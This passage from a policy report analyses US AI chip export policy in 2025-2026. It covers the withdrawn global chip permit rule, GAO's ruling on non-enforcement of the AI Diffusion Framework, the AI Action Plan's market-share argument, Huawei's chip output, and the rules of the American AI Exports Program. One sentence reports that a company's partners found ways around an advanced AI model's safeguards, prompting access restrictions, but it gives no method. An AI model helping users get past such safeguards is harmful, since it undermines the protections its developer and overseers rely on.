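The condition for the largest sales supports his suspicion. The draft reportedly treated investment in the US as a possible alternative to security guarantees, but money spent on a data center in Texas does nothing to protect chips in another country. If buyers could have chosen investment instead, the largest clusters might have had weaker security conditions than medium-sized ones, unless the requirements for smaller installations also applied to them. The Reuters account leaves that unclear. The proposed site visits and monitoring were real security conditions, though, and the software to prevent clustering would have been a technical check of a kind the framework had not required.

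The Commerce Department confirmed on March 5 that it was discussing new rules. It denied that they would resemble Biden's framework, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". It said it might formalize the approach it had used in its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE, both of which had promised to invest in the United States.

On March 13 the department withdrew the rule. The White House review office posted no explanation, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). A US official told Freifeld, another Reuters reporter, that the rule had only ever been a draft. A former official told her that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration over how to reconcile AI supremacy with national security. That seems likely, since one part of the government had sent a supposedly final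 rule for review, and two weeks later another official called the discussions preliminary.

### The Government Accountability Office's decision

Meanwhile, the framework was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether Commerce could set the rule aside with a press release. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, before a new rule can take effect, the agency must send it to both houses of Congress and to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO. Congress can then use special procedures to reject the rule. Commerce had not sent the press release to Congress or the Comptroller General.

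GAO answered on May 12 in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), which treated the planned rescission and the order not to enforce the rule separately. Commerce argued that it had only begun rescinding the framework, though the web version of its press release "announced" a rescission while the PDF version "initiated" one. GAO accepted that the rescission was not final, so it had nothing to review on that point. But the order to enforcement officials was already complete. Commerce had not issued it as a draft or asked for comments, and had described no later step that would confirm or change it.

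GAO then asked whether that order was a rule. The Act uses administrative law's broad definition of a rule as an agency statement with future effect that implements law or policy or describes the agency's procedures. GAO found that the order met this definition because it came from Commerce, applied to every company the framework covered, and changed how officials would treat those companies from then on.

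Commerce made two main arguments. The first was that the press release failed a court's test for when an agency's action is final. GAO replied that courts use the test to decide when a company can sue, and that it does not determine what Congress may review. Commerce's second argument was that it was merely using its discretion over enforcement. The Act exempts rules about an agency's own procedures if they do not substantially affect outsiders, and GAO had applied that exemption to enforcement policies before, as it did in 2018 for a Justice Department policy of prosecuting everyone who entered the country illegally.

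GAO distinguished that case because immigration law had imposed the same duties before and after the policy, whereas it found that Commerce had effectively suspended a whole set of licensing and reporting duties. GAO considered Commerce's action closer to the one in its January 2026 decision about a regulator that told credit unions in a press statement that they no longer had to report certain fee income. GAO also quoted Commerce's prediction that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with calling non-enforcement an internal matter.

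This distinction is less clear than GAO suggested. GAO itself insisted that the framework was still legally in effect, so on paper exporters had the same duties as before, just as migrants had in 2018. Its better argument was that the BIS order went further than the actions GAO had exempted. The Justice Department had decided how strictly to enforce a law, and the Education Department had suspended some penalties on student borrowers for twelve months while their payments remained due. BIS had said it would not enforce the framework at all, and had set no end date.

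The decision changed little in practice. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, point out that GAO cannot force BIS to enforce a rule. Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record. But to overturn the non-enforcement policy under the Act, Congress would have had to pass a resolution and get President Trump's signature or override his veto. GAO's decision also did not cover the three guidance documents.

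Exporters still had some reason to worry. The law firm Pillsbury advised them to keep checking their sales against the framework, because it remained legally in effect and the government has five years to bring a case. A company that sent a large order of H100s to Poland without a license in June 2025 could in theory face a penalty until June 2030, during the next president's term. It would probably have a good defense, because it could argue that it had relied on BIS's announcement. General Prohibition 10 can also apply to companies that later buy or service goods exported in violation of the rules.

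### Chinese subsidiaries outside China

The non-enforcement policy also cast doubt on the 2023 license requirement for sales to foreign subsidiaries of companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau, which the Trump administration wanted to keep. The framework had made this requirement partly redundant by requiring a license for every destination. As Crowell & Moring (2026) explain, BIS therefore moved the requirement for the most powerful chips from an older section of the regulations to the new worldwide one, which it then stopped enforcing. Exporters could reasonably ask whether they still needed a license to sell H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. There was less doubt about weaker chips, because BIS had left the requirement for those in the older section.

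On May 31, 2026, BIS answered in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the license requirement still applied because it was older than the framework. The non-enforcement policy did not cover sales of the most powerful chips to buyers from arms-embargoed countries or Macau. BIS was thus enforcing one part of a provision but not the rest. In June, its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the requirement also covered servers containing the chips.

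This was probably what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had intended. In its May 2025 diversion guidance, BIS had told exporters to be suspicious of a customer that would not disclose where its parent company was located. Its January 2026 rule on sales to China had kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China, which makes sense only if those subsidiaries needed licenses. Still, BIS took more than a year to settle the question directly, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig thought some companies had assumed the pause in enforcement was broader than it was.

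According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, BIS could now pursue exporters who had made that mistake on a strict liability basis, meaning without having to prove that they knew they were breaking the rules. BIS was more lenient with data centers. It told "bona fide operators" whose activities were otherwise lawful that the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing their chips "until further notice". Rosenbaum and Levitt note that BIS did not define that term. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, advised operators to reassess their obligations whenever they took on new clients or added capacity.

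The guidance concerned only sales, so Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad, subject to the controls on military and weapons uses.

### Which requirements had force

The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) concluded in May 2025 that the rules from before the framework remained in effect, and BIS acted on the same view. The table compares the framework's main requirements with what BIS enforced. All of these requirements stayed in the federal code until November 2026.

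| Requirement in the framework | Practical force, May 2025 to November 2026 |
|---|---|
| License to send the most powerful chips to any country | Only for destinations already covered in 2023, and for companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau anywhere |
| Caps on chips for each middle-group country | None |
| Limits on where cloud companies put their chips | None |
| Physical, cyber and personnel standards for validated data centers | None as general rules; officials could put similar terms in an individual license |
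| Disclosure of cloud customers by national validated end users | None as a general rule; BIS advised sellers to ask cloud providers about their users |
| License to export the weights of the most advanced closed models | None |

The largest gap in the law concerned model weights. BIS could still apply its 2022 and 2023 requirements to chips, but it had no specific control on weights before the framework. A developer could now send a frontier model's weights to a company in Poland without a license, and the main limit on sending them elsewhere was the broader controls on military and weapons uses.

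Officials therefore decided large license applications under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the chip rules of 2022 and 2023. Those rules already covered the Gulf states. They set no standard for guarding a data center or screening its customers, but they let officials attach conditions to each license. Commerce used this power in November 2025, when it approved the sales to G42 and Humain. Alper and Nellis report that Saudi Arabia had to give government assurances to get its chips, much as a country would have done to raise its cap under the framework. Officials could still set security requirements in individual deals, but buyers elsewhere had no published standard to meet.

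Where the 2023 rules required no license, officials could not attach conditions to a sale. A Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could order 100,000 H100s without agreeing to any security standard, and the seller largely determined how closely the company's customers were examined. That lasted until November 19, 2026, when, according to Morrison Foerster, BIS restored the older license requirements in law and extended them to Malaysia and four other countries.

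## The July 2025 AI Action Plan and the argument that market share is security

On July 23, 2025, ten weeks after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Framework, the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which covers innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed it with David Sacks, the adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who was also acting national security adviser. Under the framework, BIS had treated a large chip sale as a risk for the buyer to reduce with guards, records and inspections. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio presented sales as a way to make the United States safer, because a country that bought American AI would not depend on China's.

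### Orders on exports, advice on controls

*2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the copy of the plan in AGORA, a database of AI policy, recommends selling the whole American AI "stack", meaning everything from chips and models to finished applications and technical standards, to any country that would join an American-led AI alliance. The Commerce Department would collect proposals from groups of companies, and other agencies would help them close deals that met "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". The plan does not define those requirements, whereas BIS had used 19 numbered paragraphs to define the security requirements for the framework's validated data centers.

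The same document recommends stricter controls, but few of them would ask anything of a foreign buyer.

| Recommendation | Who would lead | What it could require of others |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble full-stack export packages | Commerce | Buyers meet security requirements that the plan does not define |
| Explore location checks on AI chips | Commerce and White House staff, with industry | Chips that can show they are not in a country of concern |
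| Work with intelligence agencies against diversion | Commerce | More monitoring of buyers in high-risk countries, especially where BIS has no resident officer |
| Write standards for high-security data centers | Defense Department, intelligence agencies and others | Nothing from foreign buyers; the standards are for US military and intelligence work |
| Evaluate frontier models for national security risks | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute | Cooperation from developers, with no stated penalty for refusing |

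All of this was advice, listed under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions". The introduction, which the blogger Ernest Chiang reproduces, gives the plan's objective as "to articulate policy recommendations". None of the items in the table has a deadline. The closest the plan comes to a schedule is a request for meetings on AI evaluation at least twice a year. White House officials expected agencies to carry out the plan within six to twelve months, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025).

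President Trump signed three executive orders the day the plan was released, and unlike the plan, they bound agencies. One covered the AI models that the government buys, another covered data center permits, and the third, Executive Order 14320, gave Commerce 90 days to set up the export program. None dealt with chip location, diversion, high-security standards or the evaluation of dangerous capabilities. The export program therefore had legal force and a deadline from the first day, while the controls depended on officials choosing to pursue them.

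According to Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, safety advocates were still pleasantly surprised, partly because the plan endorsed location checks and kept CAISI in charge of standards. An analyst writing for ETO, a technology policy project at Georgetown University, warned that CAISI might struggle to do everything the plan assigned it.

Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that, of the 103 recommendations it counted in the plan, agencies had completed 7 by August 27, 2026, partly carried out 54 and started on 9. The think tank could not verify the other 33. The government's standards institute had drafted an analysis of threats to AI data centers with some basic recommendations, but the draft fell far short of a standard that could keep out the most capable foreign governments. CAISI had evaluated several Chinese models, including DeepSeek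 V4 Pro, but the Wilson Center found no public evidence of how agencies used the results. The plan did not require CAISI to evaluate a model before its developer sold it abroad.

### The argument for selling

The plan gives its reasons for exporting AI in a few sentences. Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, explained them more fully in interviews and speeches. Put together, the argument has four premises:

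1. **Other countries will buy AI from someone.** The plan calls a failure to meet their demand "an unforced error" that would send them to America's rivals. Sacks opposed selling China the best chips, but he told Fox Business that the United States would regret restricting sales to everyone else.
2. **Early suppliers set standards and are hard to replace.** Sacks told the radio host Hugh Hewitt that having the most developers on a platform "creates powerful lock in". In an interview on Dailymotion he gave 5G mobile networks as the precedent, a race he thought the United States had lost to Huawei.
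3. **Sales pay for research.** Krishnan made this point about the other side's money. In Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), he argues that American exports take revenue from companies like Huawei and so slow their progress.
4. **Dependence gives Washington leverage.** The plan makes this point in reverse, by warning that rivals could make American allies dependent on them. Egan, who is outside the administration, put it directly: the country that deploys the most compute worldwide will have leverage over the rules for using it.

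According to this argument, a larger American market share makes the United States more secure. By Sacks's test, the United States will have won if the American stack has 80% of the world market in five years, and lost if Huawei's chips and DeepSeek's models have 80%. Krishnan also said that winning comes down to market share, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025).

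The argument that market share is security depends mostly on two claims, that rivals can supply the buyers the US refuses and that buyers get locked in to their first supplier. Refusing a buyer does not send that buyer to Huawei if Huawei has nothing to sell, and it matters much less who sells first if buyers can switch easily.

### How much Huawei could export

Huawei spent more than a year trying to sell its Ascend AI chips abroad without completing a deal, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). In May 2025 a Malaysian minister announced that the country would use Ascend chips, but within days Malaysia was playing this down, Fortune (2025) reported. A Bloomberg story carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025) described talks in Saudi Arabia and a possible sale of about 3,000 chips in Malaysia. It also quoted a senior Trump administration official's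 estimate that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, when Chinese demand exceeded a million.

That estimate was probably too low. The research organization Epoch AI later put Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000 chips, though its leading chip that year used processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. The higher figure does little to change the comparison with Nvidia. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, used 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive assumption and still found that Huawei would produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia.

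Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million chips, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million. If those two companies were the whole market, Nvidia would have about 96% of it, well above the share that Sacks said would count as winning. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI expects Chinese companies' stockpiles of foreign memory to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

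In August 2026 Huawei offered the Egyptian government 2,008 Ascend chips for AI data centers, which would be its first confirmed export of them. Epoch AI rates Huawei's newest chip at about half an H100, so the order would equal roughly 1,000 H100s. Under the AI Diffusion Framework, a single Egyptian company could have imported more than that from the United States every year without a license. The State Department nevertheless tried to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September Malaysia was leaning toward Huawei's 910C for a $494 million national AI project but had not signed anything. BIS had named that chip in its May 2025 warning about Chinese chips.

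Huawei has also started renting out its chips through a computing service based on the Ascend 950, which it opened to customers outside China on November 30, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei could reach foreign customers this way without exporting hardware, but the service draws on the same limited supply of chips.

The Egyptian order would take little more than 0.1 percent of Huawei's yearly output, so Huawei can already compete for small national projects, but it could not have replaced Nvidia in a large one. McGuire calculated that the 35,000 advanced chips the United States planned to sell to the UAE had half the total processing power of all the AI chips Huawei made in China in 2025. American officials could therefore have insisted on strict security conditions for large sales in 2025 and 2026 without much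 risk of losing the sales to China.

Supporters of the plan can reply that buyers are choosing suppliers now for a market in which Huawei will be stronger. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That is at most about 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but it would be plenty to export. The supporters' argument holds only if today's buyers will find it hard to switch suppliers later.

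### How easily buyers switch

The best evidence for lock-in comes from DeepSeek. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Developers have spent years building on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and Huawei's equivalent is much less mature. Chinese AI companies still prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

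China as a whole is the best evidence on the other side. Nvidia earned 20 to 25% of its revenue there before the export controls, according to McGuire, and Chinese developers knew its software well. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that by June 2026, as Nvidia retreated, the two Chinese companies were set to dominate the country's AI server market. That autumn Eric Xu, a Huawei chairman, said the company's Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026).

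These buyers switched under restrictions from both governments. The United States had blocked Nvidia's best chips, and Beijing had told its technology companies to stop buying others. Switching also left the buyers with weaker chips and worse software. Lock-in seems to make switching harder for a company without stopping a government determined to make it happen. This is a problem for the market-share argument, since the danger at issue is a foreign government siding with China.

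Buyers can also mix the American stack with foreign parts more easily than the 5G comparison suggests. A ministry can buy Nvidia chips and run DeepSeek's models on them. Nvidia could keep 80% of the chip market while Chinese models spread, which Sacks's test does not cover. The plan does address this problem elsewhere, by recommending support for American open-weight models because they "could become global standards".

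### Revenue, research and scarce chips

Krishnan's point about Huawei's revenue applies better to sales to China than to sales to the rest of the world. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Huawei's AI chip revenue could reach $12 billion in 2026, up at least 60%, on strong demand from Chinese companies. Selling Nvidia chips to Egypt or the UAE does not reduce that revenue. Huawei is also limited less by money than by US controls, which keep it from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines or enough memory.

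Foreign sales can pay for American companies' research, but only if they add to total sales. McGuire wrote that Nvidia could barely keep up with demand in the United States. A company that can sell every chip at home earns little extra by sending some abroad, at least until its suppliers expand. Axios also saw an inconsistency in the administration wanting American companies to earn more for research while demanding a share of their revenue from sales to China.

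If chips were that scarce, exports could also leave American users short. Senate Democrats objected that the Gulf deals deprived American developers of "highly sought-after chips needed here", according to the think tank CEPA. The plan for the UAE that Egan describes allowed 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, or about 8% of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. The memory shortage affected Nvidia too, and the company was reducing the memory in its next flagship chip.

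But American companies were also short of electricity. The Wilson Center notes that industry leaders such as Microsoft's Satya Nadella repeatedly called energy a growing bottleneck, and chips can't be used until they have power. Some exported chips also go to American cloud companies, whose foreign data centers can serve customers in the United States. Exports therefore probably did not reduce the supply for American users one for one, though the memory shortage means they probably did reduce it.

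### Computing power as a strategic asset

The shortage of power at home made the Gulf, with its plentiful energy and capital, an attractive place to build. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis reports the view that Gulf money offered the most viable way to expand the American AI industry. In *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue against building there, citing Russia's sale of Alaska to the United States in 1867 for $7.2 million. Alaska has since earned more than $180 billion in state oil revenue. They consider computing power a strategic resource in itself, and argue that the United States, having escaped dependence on the Gulf's oil, should not come to depend on the Gulf for AI.

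If they are right, market share is a poor measure of security, because a sale hands over the asset that matters. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had described the opposite strategy, in which the United States and trusted partners keep physical control of the means to develop the most advanced AI.

Egan tries to combine the two positions by keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies while giving other partners "subfrontier" amounts of compute. This would win customers without giving away the lead, but someone has to set and enforce a limit on the size of foreign clusters. The Action Plan doesn't recommend any such limits, though the framework had set them.

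Much of the disagreement depends on how soon AI becomes decisive. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) contrasts a sprint toward artificial general intelligence with a marathon in which countries gradually put AI to use, and argues for preparing for the marathon. Market share matters most in a marathon. In a sprint lasting a few years, lock-in would have little time to develop, and the location and ownership of the largest computing clusters would matter more.

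### Leverage after delivery

Critics of the export policy can also object that Washington has the most leverage before the chips leave. Once a buyer has them, they run without anyone's permission, and they stay useful for years. The H100 of 2022 still has more computing power than Huawei's best chip of 2026. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) therefore asked whether President Trump had used America's considerable leverage to reduce the risks when he made the deals.

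The reply is that buyers will want each new generation of chips, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to have about 17.5 times the computing power of Huawei's by 2027. A government that broke its promises could keep its old chips but would fall further behind every year. Officials can strengthen the threat of withholding new chips by approving deliveries in stages. They can also require an American company to run the data center, since an operator can still shut out a prohibited customer after the chips arrive. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* finds that the Gulf projects vary significantly in how much operational control the American side keeps.

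Washington has even more control over models that foreigners use over a network. According to the Wilson Center, the administration temporarily restricted foreigners' access to an advanced Anthropic model in June 2026 after the company's partners found ways around its safeguards. A month later, Whitford and Dress (2026) judged in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the White House's handling of security problems had departed from the plan and unsettled the market. Each use of this control gives foreign customers a reason to reduce their exposure to it. Egan found that even close allies were already calling for non-US computing power.

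## The American AI Exports Program and its 33 designated consortia

On July 23, 2025, the day the White House published the AI Action Plan, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which turned the plan's advice on selling American AI into a program. He told the Commerce Department to invite full-stack export packages from groups of companies, called consortia, choose the packages that served the national interest, and help sell them abroad. Commerce designated the first 33 consortia on November 16, 2026. By then the administration had renamed the effort the American SI Exports Program.

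Almost all of the program's conditions apply to the American companies selling the packages. A foreign government that buys a package has no obligations under the program, though BIS can attach conditions if the sale needs an export license.

### From the order to the call for proposals

President Trump's order aimed to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on AI from US adversaries. According to the International Trade Administration's (ITA) summary in the Federal Register, every proposal had to offer a full stack, name target countries or regions, explain who would build, own and operate the data centers, list the federal support the companies wanted, and comply with export controls. The order also made a committee chaired by the Secretary of State responsible for coordinating financing. The committee could draw on loans and guarantees from the Export-Import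 Bank, equity investments and political risk insurance from the Development Finance Corporation, and government-funded feasibility studies.

Commerce announced the program on October 21, 2025, according to *Press Releases* from the International Trade Administration (ITA). That was the order's deadline, but Commerce was not yet ready to take applications. The ITA first asked the public 28 questions, including how many consortia to choose, when to admit foreign "national champions", and whether companies should have to meet conditions beyond existing law to get federal support. None of the questions concerned testing AI models for dangerous capabilities.

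The ITA received 238 comments after extending its original November 28 deadline at the industry's request. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank, called the program a strong opportunity to cement the American lead over China in *American AI Exports Program* (2025). The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) was more guarded. It wanted the government to spend public money only on strategically important exports that the private market would not have delivered, and to build the program on effective national security standards.

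Companies could apply from April 1, 2026, more than eight months after the order, and had until June 30. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the rollout as delayed and sometimes confused.

### Assembling a consortium

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets the rules for applicants. A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team that offers a complete AI system to foreign buyers. It doesn't need a particular customer when it applies, but it must cover five layers. The examples in the table come mostly from Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* (2025).

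| Layer | Examples | Main test of content or ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, storage, cloud services and networking | Nvidia or AMD chips, Dell servers, Amazon or Microsoft cloud services | Presumption in favor of 51% US content |
| Data pipelines and labeling | Tools from Scale AI or Meta | No control from a country of concern |
| AI models and systems | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | Owner at least 51% American; no control from a country of concern |
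| Security of the models and systems | Software that detects intruders | No control from a country of concern |
| Applications | Software for hospitals, farms or banks | No control from a country of concern |

In each layer, the company that supplies the most by value must be a member of the consortium. One company can cover several layers and join several consortia, and Commerce set no minimum number of members. A company with a product range as broad as Microsoft's could therefore supply most of a package itself.

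One company, the anchor member, leads the consortium, files the proposal and deals with the government. It must have sold products or services internationally and be able to manage delivery in several countries. It must also be an American company with its main place of business in the United States. The American subsidiary of a foreign company cannot be an anchor, even if the parent is British or Japanese, and neither can an American company under Chinese control. The U.S. Department of Commerce does not ask the anchor for proof that the other members have agreed to take part, but it says in its *FAQs* that it expects agreements to exist and encourages anchors to describe them.

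Commerce presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of the value of its hardware layer comes from manufacturing in the United States, counting American parts, assembly and related services. Suppose a hardware layer costs $100 million, of which $70 million pays for chips made in Taiwan and the rest is American. Its US content is 30%, and it reaches 51% only if $21 million of the chips' price, or 30% of it, also counts as American. A package built around Nvidia's best chips, which mostly come from Taiwan, could easily fall short.

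Commerce may still accept a package below 51% or reject one above it. If officials learn that a package falls short, they may ask the companies to adjust it.

**Countries of concern.** No member, subcontractor or local partner may be based in a country of concern, or be majority-controlled by its government, companies or citizens. Commerce takes its list of these countries, which includes China, from the defense authorization law for 2026. The full title of a memo from the law firm Simpson Thacher, *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), ends with "Excluding PRC Companies and Technologies", which slightly overstates the rule for hardware. Applicants must disclose any hardware from such companies, but Commerce does not forbid it outright. A server with a Chinese power supply could presumably qualify if the power supply's manufacturer was an ordinary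 supplier and not a subcontractor.

Companies from other countries can join. For example, an Israeli company could provide the cybersecurity layer of a package, and a South Korean company could provide the applications.

The ownership rules are stricter for models than for the other layers. American people or companies must own and control at least 51% of the company that holds the rights to the model. No country of concern, nor any of its companies or citizens, may own or control that company through a voting or ownership interest. This ban does not specify a majority interest, as Commerce's rules for the other layers do, so it could also exclude a developer that a Chinese investor controls through a minority stake.

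A consortium can also offer an open-weight model from a foreign developer, such as a French company, if a qualifying American company handles its deployment, fine-tuning, security and support. Models from countries of concern are excluded, so no package can include DeepSeek's models, whoever runs them. Commerce did not explain how it would treat an American company's model built by further training a Chinese open-weight model.

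In exceptional cases, Commerce can let a foreign company, called a **National Champion Enterprise**, supply the largest share of the hardware, the AI models, or both. The Secretary of Commerce must first consult the White House science office and the Departments of State, War (formerly Defense) and Energy, then find that this advances the US national interest. The exception applies only to packages for the company's home country. A French developer could supply its own closed model in a package for France, but not in one for Germany.

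Under this exception, a consortium could still sell American chips, cloud services or security software to governments that want their own AI models. The exception waives only the hardware and model ownership tests, so the ban on members from countries of concern still applies.

### How Commerce decides

The anchor files the proposal through an online portal. The proposal describes the members, the full package and its American hardware content, the target markets, and who will build, own and operate the system. It also lists the kinds of federal help that would be most useful, explains why the package serves the national interest, discloses any hardware from countries of concern, and identifies likely export control problems. Letters from interested buyers are optional.

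Applicants can leave out the end users when they address export controls, since they may not know them yet. This limits how much security the selection process can provide. Officials can check whether the sellers have a good compliance program, but not whether an unknown buyer would let a Chinese military company use its data center. They can check that only when they review a license application, if the sale needs one.

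The International Trade Administration (ITA) receives applications on the secretary's behalf through its National AI Center, since renamed. The ITA's *National SI Center* (2026) describes the center as the main national gateway for exporting these technologies. Commerce promised to check each application for completeness within 14 business days and to aim for a decision within 60 days after that. Officials from the other departments join the substantive review, in which Commerce weighs four considerations.

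| Consideration | What officials examine | Kind of condition |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with program requirements | The five layers, US hardware content, American model ownership, exclusion of countries of concern | Mostly commercial, partly security |
| Goals of Executive Order 14320 | Whether the package would extend American leadership and reduce dependence on adversaries' AI | Mostly commercial |
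| National security posture | Export controls, likely uses and users, cybersecurity, other ways of reducing risk | Security |
| Cybersecurity architecture and standards | Protection of the AI systems, in line with American or comparable standards | Security |

Commerce does not use a scoring formula or rank the proposals, and it can weigh each consideration differently for different packages or target markets. It also set no limit on the number of designations and promised to designate any proposal it found to be in the national interest, so applicants have to satisfy the officials but do not have to beat each other. This flexibility is reasonable for packages as different as a cloud service and a shipment of servers, but it makes the decisions hard to check from outside because there are no scores to compare.

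The executive order's goals are difficult to classify as either a security condition or a commercial one. Administration officials would probably call them a security condition, since they argue that market share is itself a form of security. But in practice they work as a commercial condition, because a package could spread American AI widely without doing anything to prevent the theft of model weights or the diversion of chips. It is easier to call the ban on Chinese companies a security condition, because a hostile supplier could build a way into the system. The ban also protects American companies from Chinese competitors within the packages.

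The check on national security posture can exclude a consortium because of its members' conduct. In its answers to applicants, the department gives the example of a member with ties to people under criminal investigation or indictment over export controls.

Applicants must describe their privacy and cybersecurity measures and name the standards these would meet. Commerce gives two American examples from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST): the Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing risk, and Special Publication 800-53B, which sets low, moderate and high baselines for security controls. Commerce does not specify a baseline and also accepts "comparable frameworks appropriate to the target markets". The AI Diffusion Framework, by contrast, would have required FedRAMP High and a yearly outside assessment.

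Commerce relies mainly on what applicants to the exports program state about themselves and on officials' review before designation. It did not set up an outside assessment, require designated consortia to file regular reports or accept inspections, or create a procedure for removing a consortium that fails to deliver the security it promised. It could still withhold support from a consortium later, because its support is always discretionary.

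### No safety condition for the models

The call for proposals does not require safety testing of the models on offer, such as tests of whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Developers also do not have to send any test results to the government or maintain particular safeguards after the sale. The call does not mention CAISI, the government's evaluator of frontier models.

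The closest wording is "other risk-mitigation considerations", which appears under national security posture. Officials could use it to ask a developer about dangerous capabilities, but they have not told applicants to provide this information. The cybersecurity standards do not address this either, because they do not establish what a model will do for an authorized user.

Commerce could have added a safety condition without burdening the sellers much. The largest American developers already test their models for some dangerous capabilities, so Commerce could have asked applicants to submit existing results or have CAISI review them. This would have placed no duty on foreign buyers and required no new export control. Smaller developers would have found the condition harder to meet, and some companies might have stayed away to avoid showing their results to officials. But applicants were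 seeking federal help, which gave Commerce a good opportunity to ask for something in return.

### What a designated consortium gets

Commerce puts each designated package on a "menu" that American officials can show to foreign buyers. The consortium then receives one or more of the following, when officials decide that it serves US interests:

- introductions to foreign officials and advocacy for particular projects;
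- a place at program events;
- priority consideration for the export licenses its deals need;
- priority referrals to federal agencies that provide financing.

On the program website's *AI Consortia* page, the U.S. Department of Commerce tells companies that they will "receive prioritized processing" at BIS. In the formal notice, the department offers only priority consideration, as far as the law and agency procedures permit. Both versions concern when or how quickly officials handle an application, and BIS can still refuse the license.

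Designation does not guarantee financing, insurance or any particular form of advocacy, and foreign buyers can choose someone else. The government can also support a rival consortium, or an American company outside the program, in the same competition. The companies must pay for their own proposals and remain subject to antitrust law, which matters when competitors bid together.

The value of the financing referrals depends on how much money is available. The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* reported that the administration planned to support the exports with billions of dollars from the Export-Import Bank. The administration had not yet disclosed how much would go to the first round of deals or named any customers. The bank and the other agencies also apply their own lending rules, so they could prioritize a designated consortium's application and still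 reject it.

### The 33 consortia

Commerce received 78 applications (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). An application filed on the last day and found complete on time should have had an answer by about September 19. Commerce had planned to consider proposals on a rolling basis, but it named the first 33 consortia together, eight weeks after that date. BIS released its rule on remote access to chips the same day as the announcement.

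The 33 designations amount to 42% of the applications. Companies that Commerce turns down can revise their proposals and try again.

Nineteen companies lead the 33 consortia, because several anchor more than one, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). The newspaper names Microsoft, IBM, the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake as anchors. Armada (2026), which calls itself a "Sovereign SI Infrastructure company", reported that Commerce had named it a "priority team leader". The business software company Salesforce confirmed its own selection three days after the designations.

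*Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export 'Super Intelligence'* (Stan, 2026) describes the Salesforce package. The company's Hyperforce cloud platform, on US infrastructure, covers the hardware layer. Informatica manages the data, and customers build AI agents on the Agentforce platform, using Salesforce's xGen models or models from other developers.

The Salesforce package shows how broadly Commerce interprets "full stack". Its customers would mainly use software over a network rather than install Nvidia chips in their own country. If no chips change hands, BIS may have no export license through which to set conditions for the customer. Priority in the licensing queue would then do little for Salesforce, which would benefit more from introductions to foreign ministries. A consortium that ships large clusters to the Gulf, by contrast, needs licenses, and its buyers may have to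 accept detailed security terms to get them.

### Single deals and the first results

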